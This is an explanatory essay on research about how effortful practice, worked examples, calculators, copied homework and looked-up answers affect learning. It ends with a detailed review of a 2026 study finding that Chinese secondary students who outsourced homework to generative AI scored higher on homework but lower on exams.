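That gap is modest, and it may be a little inflated. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that the effect looks larger when the same person both reads and produces words, partly because people then pay different amounts of attention to each kind. But this can't explain the whole effect, since each student in Slamecka and Graf's first experiment did only one or the other. Researchers have since replicated the finding hundreds of times. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* also reports it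 for people learning the meanings of made-up words.

In one experiment, Slamecka and Graf also tested whether students remembered the cue, such as "save" when they had to produce the rhyme "cave". Students recognised the words they had produced better than words they had only read, but they recognised the cues no better, even though they had to read them to come up with the answer. The difference between cues and produced words was less clear when students had to recall them, so Slamecka and Graf left the question open. If the pattern holds more generally, a student who writes a careful question for a chatbot might remember her question better than the answer.

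Slamecka and Graf could not fully explain the effect, but they suggested that people who produce a word recall it from what they already know, and that this recall makes it easier to remember later. More exposure to the words couldn't be the reason, because everyone had said each word once. Deeper thought about meaning didn't seem to be the reason either, since the effect was about as large for rhymes as for synonyms.

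### Rereading and self-testing

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, tested recall with a task closer to schoolwork. They had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down everything they could remember of the other, with no feedback. They recalled about 70 percent of the ideas in the passage they wrote about.

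Five minutes later, a third of the students tried to recall both passages. They remembered 81 percent of the passage they had reread and 75 percent of the one they had tested themselves on. Another third, who came back after two days, recalled 54 percent of the reread passage and 68 percent of the self-tested one. The rest came back after a week and recalled 42 percent and 56 percent, respectively. Students therefore remembered about as much a week after a single self-test as they did two days after rereading.

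In a second experiment, 180 students learned one passage over four periods. They read it in all four, in the first three, or in only the first, and spent any remaining periods writing down what they remembered.

| What students did in the four periods | Average number of times they read the passage | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
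| Read in three, wrote in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, wrote in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The order after a week was the reverse of the order after five minutes. Chance could explain the gap between 56 and 61, but not the gap between either of these and 40. The students who only read remembered the least after a week, although they had been the most confident that they would remember the passage.

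The design put self-testing at a disadvantage. In *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018), Roediger and Karpicke point out that students who reread saw the whole text again, while students who tested themselves reviewed only the 70 percent or so that they could recall. Combining rereading and self-testing may work better than either alone. In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention* (2007), Karpicke and Roediger taught people lists of words, and those who alternated between studying and testing themselves remembered the most a week later.

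In these experiments, the students who tested themselves had practised writing down a passage from memory, which was exactly what the final test required. Roediger and Karpicke list this among the possible reasons for their result. It still supports self-testing for exams that ask for recall, but we can't assume that a student who has memorised a passage about sea otters can use it to solve a homework problem.

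### Why difficulty can help

The psychologist Robert Bjork calls conditions like these *desirable difficulties*. They make people do worse during practice but improve what they can do later.

One explanation is that recalling something strengthens the memory of it. In a theory that Robert and Elizabeth Bjork published in 1992, every memory has two strengths. *Retrieval strength* is how easily it comes to mind now, and *storage strength* is how firmly it is connected to the rest of what a person knows. How well someone performs now depends on retrieval strength, which can fall quickly. Storage strength slows that fall. The theory assumes that the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by practising it. A student who reads a formula and immediately reads it again gains little, because it is still fresh. If she struggles to recall it two days later and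 succeeds, she gains much more.

This theory fits the reversal between five minutes and a week, but nobody can observe storage strength directly, and other theories also fit. One is that each act of recall gives a person more ways to get back to the memory. We can be more confident that self-testing works than about why.

Difficulty can also show people what they don't know. A student who tries to explain photosynthesis with the book closed finds out where she gets stuck and can go back to that part. But this can't be the only reason difficulty helps, because Roediger and Karpicke's students gained from self-testing without a chance to go back to the text. Even a wrong answer may help. In one set of experiments, people had to guess the word paired with "whale". They almost always guessed wrong, because the answer was "mammal" and most people think of something like "ocean". After seeing the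 right answer, they remembered it better than people who had only studied the pair. A student who asks a chatbot before trying to answer misses this benefit.

Spreading the effort over time also slows forgetting. In one experiment, high school students studied French vocabulary for either 30 minutes on one day or 10 minutes on each of three days. Immediately afterwards the two groups did about equally well, but a week later the students who had spread out their practice remembered more. The British postal service commissioned a similar study of workers learning to type postcodes. Workers who practised for less time each day took more days to reach a given speed, but kept the skill better. They were also less satisfied with their training, because they could see that they were behind the others at that stage.

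Mixing different kinds of problem has a similar effect. In one experiment, people learned to find the volumes of four unfamiliar shapes. Those who did all the problems on one shape before moving on to the next got more right during practice, but those who did the problems in a random order got more right a week later. In schoolwork, mixed problems make a student work out which method each one needs, as she must in an exam. Most students don't know that this kind of difficulty helps them. In one survey, 93 percent thought that cramming study together works better than spreading it out.

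### When reading the solution works better

There is also good evidence that students should sometimes look at a solution before working it out. A *worked example* is a problem with its solution written out in steps. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, give one about a box with three red balls and two white ones, from which someone draws two balls without putting the first back. The problem is to find the chance of drawing red and then white. The student reads that the chance of red on the first draw is 3/5, that two of the remaining four balls are white, and that the answer is therefore 3/5 times 2/4, or 3/10.

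In 1985, Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on learning algebra. Students who studied worked examples got through them in much less time than students who solved the same kind of problem themselves. The worked-example group then solved similar problems faster and made fewer errors. In the last experiment, according to the online reading notes of the researcher Matuschak, both groups studied for the same amount of time, and the worked-example group took about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors.

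The usual explanation is that solving a problem without knowing the method keeps people too busy to learn it. Novices tend to compare where they are with where they want to be, look for a step that reduces the difference, and repeat. Likourezos and Kalyuga explain that this puts a heavy load on *working memory*, the small amount that people can keep in mind at once. Novices may reach the answer without noticing that all the problems have the same form. Students who have the solution in front of them can concentrate on the form.

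Sweller and Cooper found the benefit only for problems with the same structure as the ones students had studied, and even modest changes seem to have eliminated it. The benefit may also fade. *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems* (2023) reports that 72 students aged 14 and 15 improved after a course of worked examples but had lost some of the gain by a later test.

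A solution also has to be easy to follow. Atkinson and colleagues describe a geometry experiment in which students studied worked examples with the explanation separate from the diagram, so they had to keep looking from one to the other. These students did no better than students who solved problems, and were slower on the test. When the researchers wrote the explanation into the diagram, the examples worked better than problem solving. Sweller, who had worked on the geometry experiment, and another colleague later found the same thing in high school physics classes, where the worked examples were part of the homework.

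### How the advantage reverses

The advantage of worked examples depends on how much someone already knows. In 2001 Kalyuga and colleagues gave trade apprentices either worked examples or problems to solve. Inexperienced apprentices learned more from the examples and found them less demanding. Once the apprentices had more experience, the examples repeated what they already knew, and they learned more by solving problems. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. The evidence for it extends beyond one group of apprentices. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a 2025 meta-analysis pooled 176 results from 60 studies, with almost 6,000 people.

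Atkinson and colleagues connect the reversal to the stages in which people acquire a skill. Beginners solve problems by comparing them with examples they have seen, and then start to follow rules they can put into words. With longer practice they become quick and no longer need to think through the rules. Eventually, after solving many problems, they can often remember the solution. Examples help most in the early stages, but people have to solve problems to become quick.

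The experiments on testing and those on worked examples can be reconciled, because what matters is whether a learner's effort goes into the thing he is trying to learn. Roediger and Karpicke suspected that testing helps most when people can remember a fairly large share of the material. Their students had read the passage before they tried to recall it, and could already recall 70 percent. Soderstrom and Bjork similarly say that difficulty in general stops being desirable when the learner can't overcome it. A novice in front of an algebra problem has no method to recall, so his effort goes into searching for a solution.

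Students in the worked-example experiments typically studied a solution and then solved a similar problem on their own, so they had a reason to understand it. Someone who copies a solution just to hand it in doesn't have that reason.

### What to expect from a tool that supplies answers

Suppose a class has just started simultaneous equations, and each student has a chatbot that will solve any equation and show the steps. A student who has no idea where to start would probably learn more by reading a correct solution carefully and then solving the next equation alone than by staring at the page for an hour. If she copies every solution, she is unlikely to learn much, but she might not have learned much from an hour of guessing either.

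By Friday she can solve most of the equations, slowly and with some mistakes. If she uses the chatbot the same way now, she loses more, because she has something to recall and needs practice recalling it. She also doesn't make the mistakes that would have shown her which step she didn't understand. So these experiments suggest that the harm will be greatest for students who are partway through learning something and could do the work with effort. Any student, weak or strong, can be at that stage in one topic and a novice in another.

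A student who has already mastered the method may still lose a little by having AI do her homework, because people who go on practising after they can do something perfectly forget it more slowly. In an experiment from 1929, some people stopped studying a list of words as soon as they could recall all of it, while others went on for as many rounds again. Those who continued remembered more when the researcher tested them up to four weeks later. The student may lose more if she won't need the method again before the exam, though the time she saves might be worth more to her than the extra practice.

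The harm also depends on what the tool replaces. If a geography student has software format her bibliography, she loses practice in formatting, which is not what the essay was for. If she would otherwise have spent the evening rereading her notes, reading a chatbot's explanation instead might do her learning no harm. She loses most when the chatbot does the work the teacher wanted her to practise, such as putting together an argument.

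A test right after practice could miss the harm or even show a benefit. In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, rereading led to scores 6 points higher than self-testing after five minutes, but 14 points lower after a week. At Middlebury College, the lead of the students who had studied with AI shrank within a week. Part of that lead may have been temporary, though chance could also explain the change. In the experiment with the sun and the sea otters, two days was long enough for the order to reverse, but schools want skills to last until the end of the year. The questions matter too, because a test that only changes the numbers in the homework problems could make students who studied solutions look more capable than they are.

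## Homework with help and tests without it, before AI

Teachers set homework partly as practice, which builds skill when students put their effort into the thing they are trying to learn. Teachers also use homework to see what the class can do. Suppose a teacher collects 30 worksheets on adding fractions. If 20 students have added the denominators, she will teach the topic again, and if 28 worksheets are perfect, she will move on. If half of those perfect worksheets were copied, she will move on too early, and the students who copied will also have missed the practice.

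On a test without help, students who learned from their homework should do well, and if they earned their homework marks honestly, their test marks should be roughly in line with them. A large gap shows that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the student copied or worked honestly and learned little.

*A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) puts a number on how badly copying can distort the signal. Models of this type estimate a student's chance of getting a question right from her ability and the question's difficulty. This one adds a chance that she copies the answer, which makes her right whatever her ability:

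chance of a correct first answer = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

Here *c* is her chance of copying and *s* is her chance of solving the problem herself. A student who copies half the problems and could solve 40 percent of them alone will get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70 percent, right on the first try, the same as an honest student who can solve 70 percent. A teacher who takes off marks for extra attempts therefore rewards copying. In the physics homework used to fit the model, *c* averaged about 0.125 and reached 0.5 for one student.

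### Pocket calculators

American teachers and parents argued about help with schoolwork when cheap pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s. *Monograph No. 5* (1977), a collection for Canadian maths teachers, includes a bold piece by supporters from the journal *The Mathematics Teacher*, titled "Computational Skill Is Passé". It also includes the proceedings of a symposium paid for by Rockwell International, a calculator manufacturer.

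Opponents of calculators in school feared that children would depend on them and never learn arithmetic. By 1987, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) wanted calculators in every maths class from first grade, but the best estimates were that only 20 to 50 percent of elementary classes used them at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981) reports that educators liked the idea of using calculators in school much more than other people did in a 1979 survey that included parents and school board members. *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) complained that opponents were ignoring over 150 studies from the previous ten years.

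In many of those studies, students took the test without calculators, so the results bear directly on the fear. Marilyn Suydam, who ran a calculator information centre at Ohio State University, found in 1979 that about two thirds of researchers had tested students this way. The students who had used calculators in lessons still scored as well as the others or better.

The best-known summary of calculator studies began as Hembree's (1984) doctoral dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which combined 529 results from 79 studies. Each study compared students who used calculators with students who learned the same material without them. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the work in a journal two years later. In 2003 Aimee Ellington published a meta-analysis of 54 later studies.

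| | Calculators allowed on the test | Calculators not allowed on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart, 79 studies | Students of low and average ability did better at computation and problem solving. Students of high ability did better only at problem solving. | Average students did better at both, except in grade 4, where they did worse at computation. Students of high and low ability did about the same as those without calculators. |
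| Ellington, 54 studies | Students did better at both. | Results were mixed. Some skills improved and others did not change, but none got worse. |

The right-hand column, which is the one that matters for learning, gives little support to the fear. Earlier reviewers had mostly reached the same view. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, found that calculators helped computation, especially when students could also use them on the test, but did little for students' grasp of concepts. Hembree found no effect on conceptual knowledge at any grade. One reviewer disagreed in 1982 and advised against calculators in elementary school, based on five studies and some evaluations of standardised tests.

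The exception at grade 4 may be meaningful. American children of nine and ten are learning to multiply and divide long numbers by hand, so a calculator does exactly what they are supposed to be practising. An older student who uses one to find the area of a circle has usually learned to multiply already. But Hembree looked at many combinations of grade, ability and skill, so the one bad result could also be chance. If calculators do harm by replacing this practice, one might expect some harm in grades 3 and 5 as well.

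The studies also provide very little evidence about children in kindergarten to grade 2, whom parents worried about most. Most of the evidence came from grades 3 to 9. Ellington found too little research on whether students kept their skills after the lessons ended.

#### What the teachers were doing

In the typical study, one class used calculators in maths lessons and another was taught without them. The calculator class still had a teacher who explained the methods, and usually a traditional course that included arithmetic on paper. Hembree and Dessart limited their conclusion to calculators used alongside ordinary teaching. A 1981 review noted that teachers with calculators became more selective about which paper-and-pencil skills they required, and that their students got through more problems and were more likely to check whether an answer was reasonable.

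By 1982, 33 studies had also used materials written specially for calculators. In about half of them, the calculator students did significantly better, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the calculators and how much from the new materials.

NCTM's *Calculator Use*, a brief on nearly 200 studies, concludes that calculators don't harm skills and that they improve understanding. This is a fair summary of what happened in classrooms, although the NCTM had campaigned for calculators for years. But researchers mostly studied lessons, and hardly any looked at what happens when a child does forty long divisions at home, all on a calculator.

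### Copied physics homework at MIT

Students copied homework from friends long before calculators existed, but researchers had trouble measuring it because they had to rely on students to admit it. In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010), physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used records from an online homework system instead. They analysed four terms of introductory physics, which all MIT undergraduates must take. The system, MasteringPhysics, recorded when a student opened each problem and when they entered the correct answer.

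Science News' *Homework makes the grade* (2010) reports that the times fell into three clusters. Some students finished about ten minutes after opening a problem, and others a day or two later. A third group typically got it right in about a minute. David Pritchard, the professor who led the research, says the team first thought MIT must have some geniuses, then realised that these students were entering answers faster than anyone could read the question. The system showed problems one at a time, so a student couldn't have worked them all out beforehand and typed them in together.

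The method probably misses some copying, because a student who opened a problem, waited a while and then typed in a friend's answer would have looked honest. Even so, students in an anonymous survey reported about a third less copying than the method detected, which is a reason to suspect that surveys of AI use also come out too low.

In autumn 2003, according to The Tech's *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010), 51 percent of the class copied less than a tenth of their problems, 29 percent copied between 10 and 30 percent, 10 percent copied between 30 and 50 percent, and the remaining 10 percent copied more than half. These heavy copiers scored 1.3 standard deviations (SD) below the first group on the final exam, a drop that would put an average student about 10th from the bottom in a class of 100. They had copied 62 percent of their problems on average, and the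 researchers extrapolated from this to estimate that someone who copied everything would score 2 SD lower (1.3 divided by 0.62 is about 2.1). That estimate is less certain than the 1.3 SD gap because it assumes far more copying than the typical heavy copier did.

#### Whether copying caused the low scores

The MIT data mostly rule out the possibility that students copied because they were weaker to begin with. Those who went on to copy did about as well on a first-day physics test as those who didn't. Other measures of ability in maths and physics were only weakly related to copying, or not related at all. Yet students who copied more than 30 percent of their homework were over three times as likely to fail the course.

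The pattern of the losses also suggests that copying caused them. Students who copied fell behind on exam problems that needed an algebraic answer, as the copied homework did, but not on tests of concepts. In MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, argues that copiers learned the topics on which they did their own work, so copying must have caused the decline on the rest.

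This is a good argument but not a proof, because copiers also differed from other students in how they worked. Two nights before the deadline, students who copied little had done about half of the week's problems, while repeat copiers had done about 15 percent. Someone who leaves his homework until the last night may also leave his revision until then. Since he probably copies most in the topics he has neglected, even Lee's comparison between topics can't fully separate the effects of copying from the effects of neglect.

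Copying fell from about 11 percent of problems to less than 3 percent as MIT changed the course, and the failure rate fell too. But the changes included replacing big lectures with smaller, more active classes that gave students more contact with teachers, which might have cut failures even if nobody had stopped copying. In *Detection, patterns, consequences, and remediation of electronic homework copying* (2006), an earlier analysis of three of the classes, Palazzo found that repeat copiers were four times as likely not to finish the required two terms of physics on time.

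#### Honest homework that didn't help

Students can do well on homework and badly on an exam without having copied. Kontur and Terry (2013), in *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes*, studied five terms of electricity and magnetism at the United States Air Force Academy, all of which used the same online system. They sorted students into four groups by their grades in earlier maths and physics courses, then checked within each group whether students who completed more homework did better on the exams.

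In the strongest group, students who completed more homework did better on the exam, but in the weakest group they did worse. Kontur and Terry checked for copying in two ways and found no sign of it. They suggest that the problems overloaded weak students, who were allowed up to five attempts and may have hunted for the answer without learning the method. Novices who solve algebra problems without first seeing a worked example have similar trouble. It is also possible that the students in the weakest group who did the most homework were those most worried about the exam, and that they were already likely to do badly.

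Without records of answer times, teachers at both institutions would have seen much the same thing, students who did well on homework and poorly on exams. The remedy at MIT was to get students to do the work, while at the Air Force Academy it would probably have been to give weak students easier problems or more explanation.

### Answers found online

Arnold Glass, a psychologist at Rutgers University, gave his students homework that should have worked unusually well. Between lectures, they had to finish an online quiz of four to eight questions, and the exams later asked about the same facts and principles. They could see the correct answers once each quiz closed. Learning and the Brain's *How To Make Sure Homework Really Helps* explains that students were meant to guess each answer before they knew it, then recall it from memory several times over the term.

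In a 2020 paper, Glass and Mengxue Kang compared homework and exam results for 2,433 students over eleven years. They expected students to do better on the exam, since by then they had worked through each question and seen the answer. In 2008, only 14 percent of students scored higher on the homework. The share was 55 percent in 2017 and, according to a Learning and the Brain post, about 50 percent in 2018. The post describes these as the shares of students who looked up answers, but Glass and Kang didn't ask students about this until the last two years of the study.

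When asked, nearly 60 percent of students in 2017 said they usually looked up homework answers instead of producing them from memory, according to the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank. These students were far more likely to do worse on the exam than on the homework. According to Rutgers, the loss was between half a letter grade and a full one.

In Rutgers' *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades*, Glass blames smartphones for the change because it coincided with their spread and fits what students said about their homework. He argues that without a plausible alternative, "we can be confident that smartphones played a causal role".

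Other explanations are possible, though. Glass taught a course on learning and memory until 2011 and a different one, on cognition, from 2012, so the questions and exams changed partway through. The survey asked whether students looked up answers but not where, and some may have used the textbook, as students could in 2008. Nobody asked the question in the early years, so there is no way to know how much looking up increased. If Glass reused his questions, students may also have passed answers on to the next year's class.

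Glass and Kang counted students as not benefiting from homework if they scored lower on the exam than on the homework. Suppose a student in 2008 got 65 percent on the homework from memory and 75 on the exam. A similar student in 2017 looked up the homework answers and got 95, then also got 75 on the exam. Only the second student would count as not benefiting, although both knew the same amount. So the rise from 14 to 55 percent is strong evidence that homework marks became a worse signal of what students knew, but weaker evidence that students learned less.

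Glass advises students to think of an answer and enter it, even if it is a guess, before they look it up. The experiments on guessing and self-testing support this advice whatever caused the trend at Rutgers, and it would work as well with a textbook as with a phone.

### One step, the whole task and a stored answer

In all three cases, any losses were mainly in the work the help did for the student: hand computation in grade 4, algebraic problems but not concepts at MIT, and recall of facts at Rutgers.

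A calculator does only one step of a problem. A student who has to find how many 38-seat buses will carry 410 people must still decide to divide, enter the numbers correctly, and notice that 10.8 buses means 11. A student who copies a friend's solution does none of this and need not even understand the question. Looking up a stored answer falls somewhere in between, because the student has to read the question well enough to search for it and recognise the right answer, but doesn't have to recall anything.

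In most of the calculator research, teachers decided when students used calculators, and the researchers had a class without them for comparison. The students at MIT and Rutgers, however, chose to copy, at home and often close to a deadline, so their exam results reflect the kind of student who copies as well as the effect of copying. Some of the contrast between harmless calculators and harmful copying may therefore come from comparing supervised help with unsupervised help.

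Copying and searching also had limits that kept some students working. At MIT, the rate of copying was three times higher after the midterm exams than in the first three weeks because, Palazzo told MIT News, it took students about three weeks "to establish their networks". Somebody in the network also had to solve the problems. Students could use a search engine without a network, but it can only find an answer that someone has already written down. With generative AI, students need neither a network nor an existing answer.

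## Students who hand their homework to AI: evidence from schools

In one county in central China, the share of secondary students using generative AI rose from almost none in September 2022 to about 80 percent in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues, economists in Stockholm and Hong Kong, used the county education bureau's homework and exam records to study how students' marks changed after they started using AI. Their June 2026 working paper covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 and 30 months of exams.

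The county has more than a million people and a GDP per person of slightly under 6,000 dollars a year, which the researchers consider typical of China away from the richer coast. The study covered about 90 percent of the county's secondary school students. Most of the rest lived in remote rural areas.

In late June 2025, teachers sent their students a survey asking when they had first used generative AI, and told them to check the registration dates in their apps before answering. More than 96 percent gave valid answers. The most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and students used them most for maths (66 percent) and English (55 percent).

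The bureau supplied marks for weekly homework and for monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. The exams serve as unassisted tests. An online platform recorded when students opened and handed in their homework, so the researchers could estimate how long each assignment took. They rescaled the marks so that 100 is the average for students who had not started using AI, and a score of 80 is 20 percent below it.

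### Comparing changes instead of scores

The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in users' scores with the change in non-users' scores over the same period. They needed this comparison because lower marks among users than non-users in June 2025 would not be enough to show that AI had lowered them.

Suppose users and non-users both average 100 before the users start using AI. Half a year later, the users average 80 and the non-users still average 100. The estimated effect is the users' change minus the non-users' change, or −20 − 0 = −20. If the later exam were harder and the non-users dropped to 95, the estimate would be −15, because the users would probably have lost 5 points anyway. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. If users went from 105 to 85 while non-users stayed at 100, the estimate would still be −20.

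Students in the county started using AI in different months. The researchers grouped them by starting month and compared each group's change since the month before it started with the change over the same period among students who had never used AI. They then averaged the results.

This method assumes that without AI, the users' scores would have moved in parallel with those of the non-users. Nobody can check this directly, but in the ten months before the users started using AI, their average marks were only about 0.2 percent higher than the non-users'. The groups also had similar family incomes and similar proportions of boys and girls. The largest difference in background was that 16 percent of users had parents in knowledge-intensive jobs, compared with 12.5 percent of non-users.

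### Better homework, worse exams

About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and their average time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45. But their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower. Non-users' averages hardly changed on any of the three measures.

The Chinese students' exam loss was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off, averaging 13 percent over all the months since they started using AI. In the Turkish trial, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an exam within the same 90-minute session. Strömberg and colleagues think the Chinese students needed time to learn how to get their homework done with a general-purpose tool, while the Turkish chatbot came with the problems already loaded. Gaps in knowledge probably also build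 up, because a student who didn't learn last month's algebra will have trouble with this month's.

The researchers also express the 20 percent loss as 1.4 standard deviations (SD), because the SD of students' average mark across all subjects was 14.7 points. A drop of that size would put an average student about 8th from the bottom in a class of 100. In maths alone the loss was slightly larger, at 22 points, but marks varied more (the SD was 26.2), so the loss was only 0.84 SD, which would put an average student about 20th from the bottom.

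Students' averages across subjects are less spread out than their marks in a single subject, because strong and weak subjects partly cancel out. In an extreme case, one student scores 70 in maths and 130 in English and another does the reverse, so they are 60 points apart in each subject but both average 100. Losing 20 points in every subject also lowers the average by 20 points, which is a large drop compared with the differences between students' averages.

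The distinction matters when comparing this study with others, most of which test one subject. In his essay *The 50 Percent Problem* (2026), Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and wants schools to resist it, compares the 1.4 SD with American losses after the pandemic of about 0.25 SD in maths and 0.13 SD in reading. He warns that the comparison is far from exact. For maths, the figure to compare with 0.25 SD is 0.84 SD, which is still more than three times as large.

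### How the researchers inferred outsourcing

*Homework outsourcing* means having a tool or another person produce the answers instead of doing the work. Strömberg and colleagues couldn't see what students typed into their chatbots, so they used the time students took to identify outsourcing, as the physicists at MIT had done with copied homework. Students who didn't use AI rarely took less than 50 minutes over an assignment, so they counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully.

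By this definition, 58 percent of users outsourced their homework and 34 percent did so fully. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, the shares were 81 percent and 50 percent. The fast students scored very high on homework, about as high as AI tools score on similar problems, and very low on exams. Some may have copied from a classmate instead, but students could do that before AI too, and hardly any non-users were this fast.

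Among non-users, students with better homework also did better in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework, those with higher homework scores had lower exam scores. Users who scored 100 on homework took 62 minutes on average to do it, and those who scored 120 took 43. A teacher therefore had reason to worry if a user's homework went from good to excellent. The researchers suggest that parents and teachers check how long students work instead of how good the homework is.

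#### Users who still took their time

Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. Their exam scores were about the same as those of non-users who took equally long, and their homework scores were higher, which suggests that they used AI on the homework. They had been about average students before they started using AI, so ability doesn't explain why they did as well as non-users on the exams.

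According to Riley, *The Economist* took this as a sign that AI can make learning more productive for people who use it intelligently, and a researcher at Google made a similar argument. Riley replies that comparing students who spend the same time on homework leaves out AI's main effect, which was to make them spend less. He also asked Strömberg how many users still worked for a long time. Only 20 students had ever averaged 75 minutes after starting to use AI, each in a single month. Among those who had used it for more than five months, only four spent more than 65 minutes.

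Riley is right that few students kept working as they had before. But the result is evidence against the idea that AI spoils homework for everyone who uses it. It doesn't show that the other students would do as well if their parents made them sit at a desk for an hour. The students who kept their homework time chose to, perhaps because they were more careful or had stricter parents. Nor does the result show that AI helped, since their homework was better but their exam scores weren't.

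These students may also have lost a little. Non-users who spent longer on homework did better in exams, so a student who used to take 64 minutes and now takes 55 could score as well as non-users who take 55 and still do slightly worse than before. Strömberg and colleagues describe the losses in this group as small.

### Which subjects and students lost most

Losses were largest in the social sciences, especially politics and geography, at 27 percent on average. They were about 22 percent in maths and the sciences, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. Most trials of AI in education have tested maths, programming or foreign languages, so they have largely missed the subjects where students in this county lost most.

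Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent on their monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30 percent. This is consistent with AI causing the losses, but students who were losing interest in school for other reasons might also have used it more. Boys lost slightly more than girls (21.6 percent against 18.4), mostly because they used AI for more hours.

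Marks fell by 24 percent for the third of students with the highest marks before AI, and by 16 percent for the lowest third. Some of this gap arises because the researchers measured every loss against the same average of 100, and good students have more marks to lose. The gap also fits the experiments on self-testing and worked examples, which suggest that students who could do the work with some effort lose most by skipping it.

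Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24 percent, compared with 17 percent in grades 10 to 12. Local teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI.

The loss also seems to have shrunk over time. Among students who had used AI for exactly five months, it fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. The researchers found a similar decline when they followed only students who had started in October 2022, so it didn't come from a change in who was using AI. They suggest that students or teachers were adapting. Riley doubts that the trend will continue, because the AI agents that companies now market to students can complete a whole assignment with hardly any involvement from the student. He also expects more students to start using AI, so the total harm could grow even if each user loses less.

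### The entrance exams

The *Zhongkao*, at the end of grade 9, decides which high school Chinese students can attend, and the *Gaokao*, at the end of grade 12, decides college admission. By June 2025, students who used AI had lost an average of about 7 percent on each exam. Losses were much larger, at 24 percent on the Zhongkao and 18 percent on the Gaokao, but only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Few students had, because AI use in the county stayed low throughout 2023.

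| Loss in June 2025, compared with non-users | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly exam, all users | 14% | 11% |
| Entrance exam, all users | 7% | 7% |
| Monthly exam, users for two years or more | 21% | 14% |
| Entrance exam, users for two years or more | 24% | 18% |

Press reports have often applied the larger numbers to everyone. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, reported that overall student performance had fallen by 24 percent on the high school exam and 18 percent on the college exam. Fortune (2026) gave 18 to 24 percent as the drop on the college exam alone. The abstract of the working paper includes the 18 and 24 percent figures but not the 7 percent, which may explain the mistake. Across all students in grades 9 and 12, including the roughly one in five who didn't use AI, a 7 percent loss among users comes to about 5.5 percent.

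The entrance exams cover several years of material, while the monthly exams test what students have just been taught. A student who started outsourcing her homework in January 2025 would soon do worse on the monthly exams, but she would take the Gaokao having learned two and a half years of high school material before she began outsourcing. This is a good reason to expect the entrance-exam loss to grow slowly, and studies lasting a few weeks could miss most of it.

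### Other explanations for the lower scores

Students in the county were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else could have lowered the users' scores. In an October 2026 podcast, *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Owen Henkel mentioned three weaknesses: students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. (Henkel is an AI researcher at Oxford, not the Henkel who ran the museum experiments.) Riley asked three education researchers to review the methods, and all three thought well of them.

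Students reported in June 2025 when they had started using AI, in some cases more than two years earlier, so some of the dates may be wrong. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if the reported dates were too late, exam scores would have started falling before them, and they didn't. If the dates were too early, for example because students registered an account and ignored it for months, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it did, but its eventual size would be the same.

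This is convincing for the main result, but the earliest start dates are odd. Some students reported starting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Doubao came out, yet the researchers already estimate a loss of about 25 percent for them by early 2023. It is unclear what they could have been using. They may have misremembered, or counted an older homework app as generative AI. There were too few of them to affect the 20 percent figure much. But two other results are much less secure than the main one, because the two-year losses on the entrance exams depend entirely on students who say they started by June 2023, and the decline from 25 percent to 16 percent starts with them too.

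In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes raises the possibility that a bad event, such as parents leaving to work in a distant city, might lead a student to start using AI and stop studying in the same month. The researchers reply that such events also happen to students who don't use AI, and only five of those students ever lost 20 percent across all subjects within six months. Demombynes accepts that bad events can't be the whole explanation, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate. That seems right, since some of the users surely had other troubles.

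Teachers who saw marks falling might have set easier exams, so the researchers checked exams that were the same in every school in the county, and found a loss of about 23 percent. AI users with free evenings might also have distracted their friends, but non-users did no worse in classes where more of their classmates used AI.

The platform measured homework time from when a student opened an assignment to when they handed it in. Breaks therefore made students seem slower, and seeing the questions beforehand made them seem faster. For some students the researchers also had exact times, and 99 percent of these students finished each assignment before opening the next, so overlapping assignments can't have distorted the times much. The exam losses don't depend on this measure, but the conclusion that outsourcing caused them does.

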